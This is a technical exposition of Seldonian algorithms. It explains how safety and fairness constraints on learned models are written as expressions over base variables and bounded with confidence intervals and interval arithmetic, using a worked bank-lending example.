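# Building safety constraints for learning algorithms from measurable quantities and their confidence intervals

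## Why constraints are built from simpler quantities

A machine learning algorithm takes data and returns a model, for instance a rule that approves or refuses loan applications. Most algorithms look for the model that makes the fewest mistakes, but an accurate model can still behave in ways its user would not accept, such as approving far fewer women than men. With a Seldonian algorithm, the user also specifies a measure of the unwanted behavior, a limit on that measure, and a tolerable chance that the returned model exceeds the limit. The algorithm returns a model only if the data show, with the requested confidence, that the measure stays within the limit. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019) proposed the design in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* and named it after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*.

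The measure is often a formula that we cannot estimate from data in the way the standard statistical guarantees require. Suppose a bank wants its model to approve women at no less than 80 percent of the rate at which it approves men. On the records of 3,000 men and 1,000 women, the model approves 1,500 of the men and 450 of the women. The rates are 0.50 and 0.45, so their ratio is 0.90, above the required 0.80. But these rates describe only the 4,000 people in the records. The bank needs to know how low the ratio could plausibly be among future applicants, and that is awkward to work out for a ratio.

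### The guarantee

The user states a behavioral constraint, which is a pair: a constraint function g and a failure probability δ. The constraint function assigns a number to every possible model, and the user writes it so that zero or less is acceptable. For the bank, g is 0.80 minus the ratio of the women's approval rate to the men's. The failure probability is the largest acceptable chance that the algorithm returns a model that breaks the constraint, say 0.05. Write D for the data, a for the algorithm and a(D) for the model that comes out. The guarantee is then

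Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

The randomness comes entirely from D, because the bank could have collected different records. Any particular model either meets the constraint or breaks it, whether or not anyone knows which, so it makes no sense to speak of a 95 percent chance that this model is fair. Thomas and colleagues explain the formula by imagining many complete data sets from the same source, with the algorithm run once on each. At most roughly 100δ percent of those runs should produce a model that breaks the constraint.

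The guarantee holds only for data from the same source, so it does not cover next year's applicants if they differ from the people in the records. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the design to language models and has the same limit, because its proof assumes that prompts after deployment follow the same distribution as prompts in training.

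To meet the guarantee, the algorithm splits its data in two. It uses the first part, the candidate data, to search for an accurate model that also looks likely to satisfy the constraint. It then tests that single model on the second part, the safety data, which played no role in the search. The test computes an upper bound on g that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. If the bound is zero or less, the algorithm returns the model, and otherwise it returns "no solution found". (In their first regression algorithm, Thomas and colleagues used 20 percent of the data for the search and 80 percent for the test.) The bound is valid only because the safety data is kept out of the search. A search through thousands of models will turn up some that look fair on the candidate data by luck, and testing them on the same data would not reveal this. *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, a tutorial from the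 same group at the University of Massachusetts, points out that with this separation even a crude search does not weaken the guarantee. The bank's 4,000 records are safety data.

The formula counts "No solution found" as a success, since Thomas and colleagues define g to be zero or less for that answer. The answer suits cases where the user can fall back on an existing procedure, as a bank usually can. According to UMass' *AI Safety*, the group's overview for general readers, it can mean that the user's demands conflict or that there is too little data for the confidence requested. A bank that wants to try again needs new safety data, according to UMass' *Advanced Topics*, because each repeat test on the same records gives a model another chance to pass by luck. The test also can't correct a model that someone else has trained, a limit that *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) raises in comparing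 Seldonian algorithms with its own method.

Because refusals count as successes, an algorithm that always refused would satisfy the guarantee but be useless. δ limits the share of all runs that return an unacceptable model, so the share of unacceptable models among those returned can be higher. If the search produced only unacceptable models, up to 5 percent of them could pass the test. Every model the bank received would then break the constraint, even though the guarantee still held. The search therefore affects what the user gets, although it doesn't affect the formula.

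### Estimates and their half-widths

The safety test needs an upper bound on a quantity nobody can observe, and the method for computing that bound starts from an unbiased estimate. An estimate is unbiased if its average over all the data sets one might have drawn equals the true value. (This sense of "unbiased" is unrelated to fairness.) For example, the share of approvals among 1,000 randomly drawn women is an unbiased estimate of the women's approval rate. The share in any one sample will be somewhat too high or too low, but these errors average to zero across samples.

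A confidence interval is a range computed from the data by a fixed procedure. Across repeated data sets, ranges computed this way contain the true value at least a stated fraction of the time. A one-sided interval limits the value in only one direction, which is enough for an upper bound. The half-width is the distance from the estimate to the end of its interval, and two methods for computing it recur in this field.

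Hoeffding's inequality applies to n independent observations that all lie between two known numbers a and b. (This a is a number, not the algorithm.) With probability at least 1 − δ, the true mean is no higher than the sample average plus

(b − a) √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

For the women's approval rate, each observation is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, so b − a is 1. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the half-width is 0.039. The estimate is 0.45, so the bank can say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is at most 0.489. Subtracting the half-width from the estimate gives a lower limit with the same confidence.

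The recipe from Student's t distribution uses the spread of the observations in place of their range:

(s / √n) · t(1 − δ, n − 1).

Here s is the sample standard deviation and t(1 − δ, n − 1) is the 1 − δ quantile of the t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For the same 1,000 women, s is 0.498 and the t value is 1.646, which gives a half-width of 0.026, a third narrower than Hoeffding's.

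The narrower interval comes from the t formula, which assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution. The central limit theorem makes this assumption reasonable for large samples, but it is never exactly true of yes-or-no data. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't need the assumption, but it gives a wider interval. Thomas and colleagues distinguish Seldonian algorithms from "quasi-Seldonian" ones, which rely on reasonable but false assumptions of this kind, so their failure probability is only approximately at most δ. They argue that a researcher should not relabel a quasi-Seldonian algorithm as Seldonian by declaring that it is only for problems where the average is exactly normal, when real problems don't meet that condition. They also defend quasi-Seldonian algorithms on practical grounds, since exact bounds can require an impractical amount of data and medical research routinely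 relies on t-tests.

### Why a ratio resists

Both recipes take as input one number per independent observation, and the mean of that number over the population is the quantity of interest. An approval rate fits this form, but the ratio of two approval rates does not, because there is no number one could assign to each applicant that would average out to the ratio.

Dividing the women's sample approval rate by the men's gives a biased estimate of the true ratio. Suppose the men's true rate is 0.5 and a small sample is equally likely to show 0.4 or 0.6. The sample rate is right on average, but its reciprocal is either 2.5 or 1.67, which averages 2.08 instead of the true value of 2. Dividing by a noisy number therefore inflates the ratio on average. This is the wrong direction for the bank, because it makes women's relative approval rate look better than it is.

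No calculation on the same records can remove the bias entirely, because when the number of yes-or-no records is fixed, the average value of any estimate is a polynomial in the two true rates, and their ratio is not a polynomial. Unbiased estimates are possible if the number of records isn't fixed in advance. Mendo (2025), in *Estimation of relative risk, odds ratio and their logarithms with guaranteed accuracy*, constructs one by sampling each group until a preset number of successes has occurred. For example, if the bank draws men at random until it has seen 100 approvals, the number of men drawn, divided by 100, is an unbiased estimate of one over the men's approval rate. This method requires an unlimited supply of new records, but the bank has only a file of 4,000.

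The bias alone matters little. *Quantifying Treatment Effects* (2024) proves that the bias of a ratio of two unbiased estimates shrinks at least in proportion to 1/n, provided the estimate in the denominator stays clear of zero. In the bank's case, the bias is about 0.0003 on a ratio of 0.90, roughly a hundredth of the ordinary sampling error. The more serious problem is that Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to the ratio, so the bank has an estimate of 0.90 but no guaranteed bound on the true ratio.

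For a particular formula, a statistician could get around this by working out an approximate normal distribution for the ratio, or by rewriting "the ratio is at least 0.80" as "0.80 times the men's rate, minus the women's rate, is at most zero", which contains no division. But Seldonian algorithms are for users who may not be statisticians, and the designer does not know in advance what formula a user will type, so the designer needs a more mechanical method.

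### Base variables

The 2019 paper specifies what the user should supply in two different ways. In its regression algorithm, which predicts a number, the user supplies a single sample statistic, written ĝ, and the paper defines g as the mean of that statistic. The user never has to know the value of g for any model. This approach is simple and lets the t formula apply directly, but it covers only measures that are means of something computable from the data.

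Even there, the construction is somewhat contrived. The paper's regression example limits the difference between the average prediction errors for two groups. To get independent observations of that difference, Thomas and colleagues pair the first person in one group with the first in the other, and so on until the smaller group runs out. With the bank's records, this would give 1,000 pairs and leave 2,000 men unused. The constraint also involves an absolute value, to which Hoeffding's inequality does not directly apply, so they test the difference in each direction separately, with half of δ for each.

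For classification, where the model makes a yes-or-no decision, the same paper lets the user type an expression made of common statistics, constants and operators. The reason, given in the supplement's section on other definitions of fairness, is that the paper's inequalities require an unbiased estimate, and some definitions have none. The supplement's example is disparate impact, the machine learning term for a constraint on the ratio of two groups' rates of favorable decisions, which is nearly the same as the bank's constraint. The method therefore computes one confidence interval for each group's rate and combines the two into an interval for g. The paper calls the terms with their own intervals base variables. It tests the method on five fairness definitions, using student grades.

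The group credits the idea to Stephen Giguere, a co-author of the paper. Giguere's interface, as UMass describes it, replaces the single function ĝ with several functions ẑ₁, ẑ₂, …, ẑₖ, each an unbiased estimate of one base variable. The designer builds in common base variables, such as the false positive rate among men, and the user combines them freely. The unbiasedness requirement now applies to the estimate of each base variable rather than to the combined function. A user may even add a base variable that has no unbiased estimate, as long as there is some way to compute a confidence interval for it. In the bank's case, all 3,000 men now count toward the men's rate without having to be paired with women.

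The method that results has four steps.

1. The user writes the formula for g. The bank types 0.80 minus the women's approval rate divided by the men's. The software reads this as a parse tree, a branching diagram with the two rates and the constant 0.80 as its leaves and the operations above them.
2. The algorithm bounds the leaves. From the safety data it computes a confidence interval for each base variable, by Hoeffding's inequality, the t formula or some other recipe, and it sets the confidence levels so that all the intervals hold together with probability at least 1 − δ.
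3. It combines the bounds, working up the tree one operation at a time, until it has an upper bound on g itself, the composed bound.
4. It compares the composed bound with zero, and returns the model if the bound is zero or less and "no solution found" if it is not.

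## Writing a constraint as an expression

The bank could type its constraint like this:

`(PR | [F]) / (PR | [M]) >= 0.8`

PR is the positive rate, the share of cases in which the model predicts 1, which here means approval. The bar and brackets restrict the rate to women or to men. The string is valid input for the Seldonian Engine, the core library of the open-source Seldonian Toolkit from the University of Massachusetts. The whole notation, as the Seldonian Toolkit's *Overview* describes it, fits in a few lines:

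```
constraint:   E   or   E <= E   or   E >= E
E:            a constant
              B   or   (B | [columns])
              E + E   or   E - E   or   E * E   or   E / E
              min(E, E)   or   max(E, E)   or   abs(E)   or   exp(E)
```

B is the name of a base variable and E is any expression, so expressions can nest to any depth.

The inequality sign is optional. To obtain g, the Engine turns A <= B into A − B, and A >= B into B − A. The bank's string becomes 0.8 minus the ratio, as before. A string without a sign is already g, so `Mean_Squared_Error - 4.0` and `4.0 >= Mean_Squared_Error` are the same constraint. The Engine rejects strict inequalities, the equals sign and strings with two inequality signs. A user who wants an approval rate between 0.4 and 0.6 can write `abs(PR - 0.5) <= 0.1` instead.

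The bar applies only to a base variable, not to a whole expression, and only in supervised learning, where each record includes the correct answer. According to the Seldonian Toolkit's *seldonian.parse_tree.nodes.BaseNode*, the bar restricts the variable to records in which every column named in the brackets equals 1. So `(FPR | [F,R1])` is the false positive rate among women who belong to race class 1. A union, such as all women plus everyone in race class 1, needs its own column in the data.

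Some base variables use only part of a group's data. The false positive rate, for example, is the approval rate among applicants who would default, so the women's rate depends only on the women who would default. If 200 of the 1,000 women in the bank's data would default, the half-width of the confidence interval from Hoeffding's inequality would grow from 0.039 to 0.087.

### Operators then and now

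*Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees* (Metevier, Giguere and colleagues, 2019) described an earlier version of the language, which allowed addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, absolute value, maximum, inverse and negation. The paper's algorithm, RobinHood, learns from a log of past decisions and their results, such as loans and whether the borrowers repaid.

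The Engine adds the minimum and the exponential to the 2019 operators. The minimum is only a shorthand, since min(a, b) equals −max(−a, −b), but no combination of those operators produces an exponential. The Seldonian Toolkit's *Seldonian Engine documentation* also lists parse-tree methods for logarithms and powers, which the overview leaves out. With powers, a user could take a square root, and so build a standard deviation from the mean of a quantity and the mean of its square.

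Neither version has the words "and" and "or", but the user can express them with max and min. The condition max(a, b) ≤ 0 holds exactly when a and b are both at or below zero, and min(a, b) ≤ 0 holds when at least one of them is. For "and", the user can also enter two separate behavioral constraints, each with its own δ, and the algorithm then returns a model only if it passes both tests. This is usually better, because a single formula has to share one δ among all its base variables. With two constraints at δ = 0.05 each, the chance of returning a model that breaks either one is still at most 0.05, because a model that breaks a constraint has to pass that constraint's test by luck.

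### Five definitions of fairness

The Seldonian Toolkit's *Tutorial E* applies the five fairness definitions from the 2019 paper to the same student data. Its model uses nine entrance exam scores to predict whether a student's grade average will reach 3.0. For the bank, the definitions look like this.

Demographic parity limits the gap between the two approval rates, here to 15 percentage points:

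`abs((PR | [M]) - (PR | [F])) <= 0.15`

The bank's sample rates of 0.50 and 0.45 differ by 5 points. Metevier and colleagues call the same definition statistical parity.

Disparate impact limits the ratio of the approval rates, so that neither group's rate falls below 80 percent of the other's:

`0.8 - min((PR | [M]) / (PR | [F]), (PR | [F]) / (PR | [M]))`

The bank's own constraint protects only women, so it needs only the second ratio. Another tutorial from the Seldonian Toolkit sets the limit at 0.9. The bank's model has a sample ratio of exactly 0.90, so that limit would leave no room for sampling error. The choice between a gap and a ratio matters most when approvals are rare. A model that approved 10 percent of men and 2 percent of women would satisfy the demographic parity constraint above, but its ratio would be 0.2.

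Equal opportunity compares false negative rates. The false negative rate is the share of refusals among applicants who would have repaid:

`abs((FNR | [M]) - (FNR | [F])) <= 0.05`

Predictive equality makes the same comparison for applicants who would not have repaid, and limits the gap in wrongful approvals:

`abs((FPR | [M]) - (FPR | [F])) <= 0.05`

Equalized odds combines the two. It uses the true positive rate, which is 1 minus the false negative rate:

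`abs((FPR | [M]) - (FPR | [F])) + abs((TPR | [M]) - (TPR | [F])) <= 0.1`

The last three definitions take repayment into account and the first two don't, so a model can satisfy the last three and violate the first two. Suppose 80 percent of men and 60 percent of women would repay. A model that predicted repayment perfectly would make no errors in either group, so it would satisfy equal opportunity, predictive equality and equalized odds. Its approval rates would be 0.80 and 0.60. Their difference of 0.20 exceeds the demographic parity limit of 0.15, and their ratio of 0.75 falls below the disparate impact threshold of 0.8.

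All five need some tolerance, because no finite set of records can show that two rates are exactly equal. The tolerance also has to be large enough for the amount of data. One example from UMass limits the gap in false positive rates to 0.01. The bank could not pass a test that strict even on approval rates, where it can use every record, because the t formula gives a confidence interval with a half-width of 0.026 for women alone.

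### Limits on error, reward and low blood sugar

Many useful constraints don't compare groups. For example, `Mean_Squared_Error <= 4.0` caps the average squared error of a model that predicts a number, and `TPR >= 0.88` requires a classifier to find at least 88 percent of the actual positives. Each expression compares one base variable with a constant.

In reinforcement learning the model is a policy, a rule for choosing actions, and the Engine's base variable `J_pi_new` is the new policy's expected reward. The records come from the old policy, so the software must estimate this reward before anyone has used the new policy. Importance sampling multiplies each recorded reward by the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded action, divided by the probability that the old policy chose it. The average of these products is an unbiased estimate, provided the old policy had some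 chance of taking every action the new one might take. If the user sets the limit at the old policy's average reward, the constraint requires the new policy to perform at least as well as the old one.

Metevier and colleagues used a constraint of this kind in a tutoring experiment. People recruited online saw one of two versions of a tutorial and then answered ten questions. One constraint required women's expected score under the new policy to be at least the women's average in the collected data. A second allowed men's expected score to fall by up to half a point. In a harder variant, the researchers reduced the share of female participants and added a tutorial that gave women wrong information but had the higher average score overall. Standard algorithms often chose that tutorial, while RobinHood frequently chose another.

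The Seldonian Toolkit's *Example* on type 1 diabetes limits low blood sugar. The policy chooses the two parameters of a formula for mealtime insulin doses, and each record is one simulated day, with a blood sugar reading every three minutes. The search maximizes a reward that penalizes readings both above and below a target of 108 mg/dL. The constraint applies to a second reward, which penalizes only readings below the target. The current treatment averaged about −5.4 on this second reward over 5,000 simulated days, so the new policy must average at least −5.4. That figure is an estimate, but the constraint treats it as an exact constant, so δ does not cover any error in it. Making the current treatment's average a second base variable would account for that error, but it would require a second confidence interval.

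### What counts as a base variable

A quantity can become a base variable in two ways. The usual way is through an unbiased estimate, for which the function ẑ returns a list of independent numbers, such as 1,000 ones and zeros for the women's approval rate. The list need not have one entry per person. For example, the Seldonian Toolkit's *seldonian.parse_tree.nodes.MEDCustomBaseNode* reproduces the pairing of men with women from the 2019 regression algorithm.

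The other way is to supply the upper and lower bounds directly. Metevier and colleagues mention this option for the standard deviation, for which an unbiased estimate can be hard or impossible to construct, and for the highest expected reward that any policy in a given set could achieve.

The Seldonian Toolkit's *seldonian.parse_tree.nodes.CVaRSQeBaseNode* covers the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of the squared error. With the level fixed at 0.1, CVaR is the mean of the largest tenth of the squared errors. Suppose that 90 of 100 predictions have a squared error of 1 and the other ten have a squared error of 20. The mean squared error is 2.9, which satisfies a cap of 4, but the CVaR is 20. A user who worries about rare large mistakes should therefore constrain the CVaR.

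CVaR doesn't fit the usual recipe because records can't be scored individually when whether an error belongs to the worst tenth depends on all the other errors. The Toolkit instead sorts the errors and applies bounds that Thomas and Erik Learned-Miller published in 2019, which require the smallest and largest possible squared error. The upper bound allows for bad cases missing from the sample by moving a small share of the probability to the largest possible error. With 1,000 records and δ = 0.05, that share is 0.039, more than a third of the worst tenth, so the bound is loose unless the largest possible error is fairly small. Once both bounds are computed, CVaR can be used in the rest of the formula like any approval rate.

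### A constraint on harmful language

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Yaswanth Chittepu and colleagues constrain a newer quantity, the harmfulness of a language model's responses. They train a second model, the cost model, on pairs of responses to the same prompt in which a label marks the more harmful one. The cost model learns to give that response the higher score. Write C(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x, and τ for the limit. The constraint function is

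g = E[C(x, y)] − τ.

This constraint needs no composition. Each prompt in the safety data yields one score, the average score estimates the expected cost, and a single t-test gives the upper bound. In the typed language, the constraint would be one base variable minus a constant. Composition would be necessary only for a more complicated constraint, such as requiring that the expected cost for prompts in one natural language be at most 1.2 times the expected cost in another.

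In 30 runs with Chittepu and colleagues' smallest model, at δ = 0.1 and τ = 0, the method never returned a model that broke the constraint. But the cost model also scored the responses in that check, so the result concerns the learned score and may not carry over to actual harm. The score's zero point is also arbitrary, because the cost model's training uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Adding 5 to every score would leave the training objective unchanged but could push an acceptable model over the limit. Safe RLHF, the earlier method on which the paper builds, has extra training terms that raise the scores of harmful responses and lower those of harmless ones. Chittepu and colleagues leave these terms out, so τ = 0 doesn't correspond to any particular level of harm.

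Letting users type any formula increases the computation needed. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) argues that RobinHood is hard to scale to large, high-dimensional data because of its black-box search and its high-probability guarantee. A black-box search tries models and uses only their results, so it suits arbitrary formulas but becomes slow when a model has many parameters. Chittepu and colleagues used one fixed constraint, so they could derive its gradient by hand and train models with up to three billion parameters. The criticism applies less to the current Engine, which can also search by gradient descent.

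### What the language leaves out

A user can include a base variable in an expression without having the data to estimate it. For example, the false negative rate measures how often the model refuses people who would have repaid, but the bank normally sees repayment only from people who received a loan. Three of the five fairness definitions above have this problem. Metevier and colleagues avoid it in their loan experiment because their German data set labels every applicant's credit as good or bad. A real bank would have to approve some applicants at random to learn the missing outcomes, or make assumptions about them that the guarantee does not cover.

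Other harms, such as the distress of an applicant who receives a curt refusal, do not appear in any record. As an alternative, UMass mentions letting users label the outcomes that contain undesirable behavior. The share of outcomes labeled this way then works as a base variable, but only if somebody can recognize the harm in each case.

The language also can't express a condition on every individual. For example, a rule might require that two applicants who differ only in race always get the same decision. The bank can check this one applicant at a time by changing the race in each record and running the model again, but it can only constrain the rate at which decisions differ. Metevier and colleagues similarly treat a policy as fair if the probability of an unfair action stays below a small constant. If the bank checked 1,000 applicants and found no differing decisions, it could say with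 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below about 0.3 percent, which still allows nearly 3,000 cases among a million applicants. Taking a maximum doesn't help, because max compares only a few quantities that the user has listed, and the user can't list future applicants.

### When the formula is wrong

The guarantee applies to the formula as written, even if the formula doesn't express what the user meant. Mistakes in these formulas are easy to make, and several have been published.

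Metevier and colleagues define disparate impact as the larger of the two approval ratios, men's over women's and women's over men's, minus (1 + ε). In their loan experiment they report ε = −0.8, which would require the larger ratio to be at most 0.2. This is impossible because one of the two ratios is always at least 1. An algorithm that enforced this formula would return "no solution found" on almost every run. The paper reports that RobinHood returned models in this experiment, so the code presumably used a different formula, most likely 0.8 minus the smaller ratio. With the printed formula, the correct setting for an 80 percent rule is ε = 0.25.

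The same paper has a reversed sign in its example about applicants who differ only in race. The estimator returns 1 when both applicants get the same decision, and the constraint function is the estimator's average minus ε. Keeping this function at or below zero would require the model to treat matched applicants differently almost every time.

The misprint in equalized odds is harder to spot. An appendix in the authors' own copy of the paper gives the formula as

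|FPR(women) − TPR(men)| + |FPR(men) − TPR(women)| − ε,

which compares one group's false positive rate with the other group's true positive rate. A perfect model has false positive rates of 0 and true positive rates of 1, so it scores 2 − ε and fails. A model that approves people by coin flip has all four rates equal and passes. In fact, any model that satisfies the formula is nearly useless. Dropping the absolute values and rearranging shows that TPR − FPR, added up over the two groups, can be at most ε, and this difference measures how well a model separates good borrowers from bad ones. A bank that copied the formula could receive a model that hardly looks at creditworthiness, with a valid guarantee attached.

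An error can also make a constraint impossible to break. In the diabetes example, the printed formula for the low blood sugar penalty is 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ times the distance below 108 mg/dL, but the code on the same page raises that distance to the fifth power. At 36 mg/dL, the lowest reading the simulation allows, the code gives a penalty of about 29 and the printed formula gives about 0.000001. Under the printed formula, every treatment would satisfy the limit of −5.4, even one that kept the patient at 36 mg/dL all day.

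Chittepu and colleagues' printed algorithm uses τ in the search but omits it from the safety test that follows. The omission makes no difference at τ = 0, but they also report results for stricter limits, down to −12. At those limits, the printed test could accept a model with an expected cost anywhere up to zero.

An impossible constraint causes repeated refusals, which give the user a reason to recheck the formula, but a constraint that always holds or favors the wrong models gives no such warning. Users can quickly check for these errors by working out g by hand for a few models whose behavior is obvious, such as one that predicts perfectly, one that approves everybody and one that approves only men. For equalized odds, checking the perfect model alone would have revealed the misprint.

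## Passing confidence intervals through the expression

Suppose the bank tightens its lending and trains a new model. On fresh safety data, again from 3,000 men and 1,000 women, it approves 1,200 men and 360 women. The approval rates are 0.40 and 0.36, so the gap is 0.04 and the smaller of the two ratios is 0.90. The bank tests the model against two constraints, each with δ = 0.05. Demographic parity allows a gap of at most 0.15, and disparate impact requires the smaller ratio to be at least 0.80. The model passes the safety test for demographic parity but fails the one for disparate impact, even though the sample rates meet both limits comfortably.

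Both formulas have the same base variables, the two approval rates, and each calculation uses the lower and upper ends of both rates' confidence intervals. Each of these four ends gets a quarter of δ, or 0.0125. Hoeffding's inequality gives a half-width of √(ln(1/0.0125) / (2n)), which is 0.027 for the men and 0.047 for the women. The men's interval runs from 0.373 to 0.427 and the women's from 0.313 to 0.407, and the rest of each calculation is arithmetic on these four numbers.

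### From the leaves to the root

A short recursive function called Bound does the arithmetic. It appears in *Constructing Constraint Objectives for Common Fairness Definitions*, the appendix to Metevier and colleagues' paper on RobinHood. If the input is a base variable, Bound returns a confidence interval computed from the safety data. If the input is an operation, such as a sum, Bound calls itself on each part and combines the resulting intervals by the rule for that operation.

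A call on the whole formula therefore works down to the leaves and back up to the root. The upper end of the root's interval is the composed bound, and the safety test does not use the lower end. A constant such as 0.15 enters as the interval [0.15, 0.15], which uses none of δ because a constant does not need to be estimated.

The current Engine works in the same order. The Seldonian Toolkit's *seldonian.parse_tree.parse_tree.ParseTree* describes a post-order traversal, in which the Engine finishes both branches below an operation before handling the operation. The Engine also stores each base variable's interval so it can reuse it when the variable appears twice in a formula.

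### A rule for each operation

The rules come from interval arithmetic, which Ramon Moore set out in *Interval Analysis* (1966) to keep track of errors in computer calculations. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a range and finds every result that numbers from those ranges could produce. In the table, x lies in [l₁, u₁] and y lies in [l₂, u₂].

| Operation | Lower end | Upper end | Example |
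|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | l₁ + l₂ | u₁ + u₂ | [1, 2] + [5, 7] = [6, 9] |
| −x | −u₁ | −l₁ | −[1, 2] = [−2, −1] |
| x − y | l₁ − u₂ | u₁ − l₂ | [5, 7] − [1, 2] = [3, 6] |
| x × y | smallest of l₁l₂, l₁u₂, u₁l₂, u₁u₂ | largest of the same four | [−2, 3] × [4, 5] = [−10, 15] |
| 1/x, zero outside the interval | 1/u₁ | 1/l₁ | 1/[4, 5] = [0.20, 0.25] |
| abs(x), zero outside the interval | smaller of abs(l₁), abs(u₁) | larger of the two | abs([−5, −2]) = [2, 5] |
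| abs(x), zero inside the interval | 0 | larger of abs(l₁), abs(u₁) | abs([−3, 2]) = [0, 3] |
| max(x, y) | max(l₁, l₂) | max(u₁, u₂) | max([1, 4], [2, 3]) = [2, 4] |
| min(x, y) | min(l₁, l₂) | min(u₁, u₂) | min([1, 4], [2, 3]) = [1, 3] |
| exp(x) | exp(l₁) | exp(u₁) | exp([0, 1]) = [1, 2.72] |
| log(x), x above zero | log(l₁) | log(u₁) | log([0.5, 2]) = [−0.69, 0.69] |

The difference x − y is largest when x is at its upper bound and y is at its lower bound, and smallest in the reverse case. The half-widths therefore add, as they do in a sum. For the bank, half-widths of 0.027 and 0.047 give the difference a half-width of 0.074.

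The product rule checks only the four products of the intervals' endpoints. If y stays fixed, the product changes linearly with x, so its extreme values occur at the ends of x's interval. The same is true of y with x fixed. When both intervals are positive, the extremes are l₁l₂ and u₁u₂, but negative numbers can change which pair gives the largest product. A misprint in the proof in the RobinHood appendix leaves u₁u₂ out of the list for the upper end, which would give the product of two quantities between 2 and 3 an upper bound of 6 instead of 9. The Bound function lists the correct four products.

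If the interval for x contains zero, the interval for |x| runs from zero to the larger of the two endpoints' absolute values. For example, [−3, 2] becomes [0, 3]. Just cutting off the negative part would give [0, 2] and miss the possibility that x is −3. UMass works through an expression tree for the gap between men's and women's squared errors in which cutting off the negative part gives the correct interval, but only because that interval extends further above zero than below it.

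The 2019 function has no separate cases for subtraction, division or the minimum. It can compute the minimum using the maximum, as before, and treat x − y as x + (−y) and x/y as x times 1/y. The Engine has a separate method for each of these three operations.

Metevier and colleagues point out that the approach extends to monotone functions, which only rise or only fall. For a rising function such as exp or log, the software applies the function to each end of the interval. For a falling function, it does the same and then swaps the ends. If a function changes direction, the software must also check the turning point. For example, the square of a number in [−1, 2] lies in [0, 4], and the lower bound of 0 comes from the turning point at 0.

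### One model, two verdicts

Here is the tree for demographic parity, with the interval at each node:

```
minus                    [-0.150, -0.036]
├── abs                  [ 0.000,  0.114]
│   └── minus            [-0.034,  0.114]
│       ├── PR | [M]     [ 0.373,  0.427]
│       └── PR | [F]     [ 0.313,  0.407]
└── 0.15                 [ 0.150,  0.150]
```

The men's rate minus the women's is at most 0.427 − 0.313 = 0.114 and at least 0.373 − 0.407 = −0.034, so the absolute difference is between 0 and 0.114. Subtracting the limit of 0.15 from 0.114 gives a composed bound of −0.036. This is below zero, so the model passes.

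It would also pass under a much stricter δ. Hoag, Kostas and colleagues illustrate the same constraint in *Seldonian Toolkit* with δ = 0.001, or 99.9 percent confidence. At that level, the half-widths grow to 0.037 and 0.064, and the bound on the gap grows to 0.142, still within 0.15.

The tree for disparate impact uses each rate twice:

```
minus                    [-0.291,  0.067]
├── 0.80                 [ 0.800,  0.800]
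└── min                  [ 0.733,  1.091]
    ├── divide           [ 0.917,  1.363]
    │   ├── PR | [M]     [ 0.373,  0.427]
    │   └── PR | [F]     [ 0.313,  0.407]
    └── divide           [ 0.733,  1.091]
        ├── PR | [F]     [ 0.313,  0.407]
        └── PR | [M]     [ 0.373,  0.427]
```

The women's rate divided by the men's could be as low as 0.313 / 0.427 = 0.733. The composed bound is therefore 0.80 − 0.733 = 0.067, which is above zero, and the algorithm returns "no solution found". This doesn't mean that the model breaks the constraint. The interval for the smaller ratio includes plenty of values above 0.80, but the bank's records can't rule out values below it. (The interval also reaches 1.091, which is impossible, since a ratio and its inverse can't both exceed 1. The rules treat the two appearances of each rate as if they were unrelated. Here that affects only the end that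 the test ignores.)

The verdicts differ because the ratio constraint is stricter. When the men's rate is 0.40, 80 percent of it is 0.32, so the ratio constraint allows a gap of only 0.08. The records show that the gap is at most 0.114, and this upper bound is below the limit of 0.15 but above the limit of about 0.08.

As approvals become rarer, a given ratio allows a smaller gap between approval rates, but Hoeffding's half-widths depend only on the number of records. The next table keeps the same 4,000 records and sample ratio of 0.90 and changes only how often the model approves people.

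| Men's rate | Women's rate | Upper bound on the gap (limit 0.15) | Lower bound on the smaller ratio (limit 0.80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.154, fails | 0.814, passes |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.124, passes | 0.765, fails |
| 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.114, passes | 0.733, fails |
| 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.084, passes | 0.340, fails |

The results reverse at high approval rates. The constraint on the gap is harder to satisfy for a bank that approves most applicants, and the constraint on the ratio is harder for a bank that approves few.

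Lowering the confidence to any reasonable level would not make the bank's model pass, because the ratio would pass on these records only if δ were about 0.89. With the same rates and the same mix of men and women, the model would pass if the bank had records for about 2,930 women and 8,780 men, nearly three times the present number.

### Why the composed bound holds

The safety test is valid only if, for any fixed model, the true value of g exceeds the composed bound with probability at most δ. Metevier and colleagues state this property as their Lemma 1. The proof combines a fact about arithmetic with one about probability.

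If every base variable's true value lies inside its interval, the root's interval must contain the true g. The subtraction rule returns a range that contains the difference between any number in the men's interval and any number in the women's, so it contains the difference between the two true rates. The absolute value rule takes that range and returns one that contains the absolute value of the true difference. The same reasoning applies to every operation up to the root.

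This argument does not depend on fairness or statistics. Hickey, Ju and van Emden, in *Interval Arithmetic*, credit Moore with the first proof of the general result, which later authors named the Fundamental Theorem of Interval Arithmetic. Their version also covers operations that are undefined for some inputs, such as division, which is undefined when the divisor is zero. They also require software to round the lower end of each interval down and the upper end up, because computers round the result of each operation. With half-widths of 0.03 to 0.05, ordinary rounding errors could change a verdict only if the composed bound fell almost exactly on zero.

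If the root's interval misses the true g, at least one leaf's interval must have missed its true value, because otherwise the arithmetic would have kept g inside the root's interval. By the union bound, the probability that at least one leaf's interval misses is at most the sum of the failure probabilities of the interval ends. The bank's intervals have four ends, each of which fails with probability at most 0.0125, so the root's interval misses g with probability at most 0.05. The algorithm can return an unacceptable model only if g is above zero and the composed bound is not. The root's interval has then missed g, so the probability of returning an unacceptable model is also at most 0.05.

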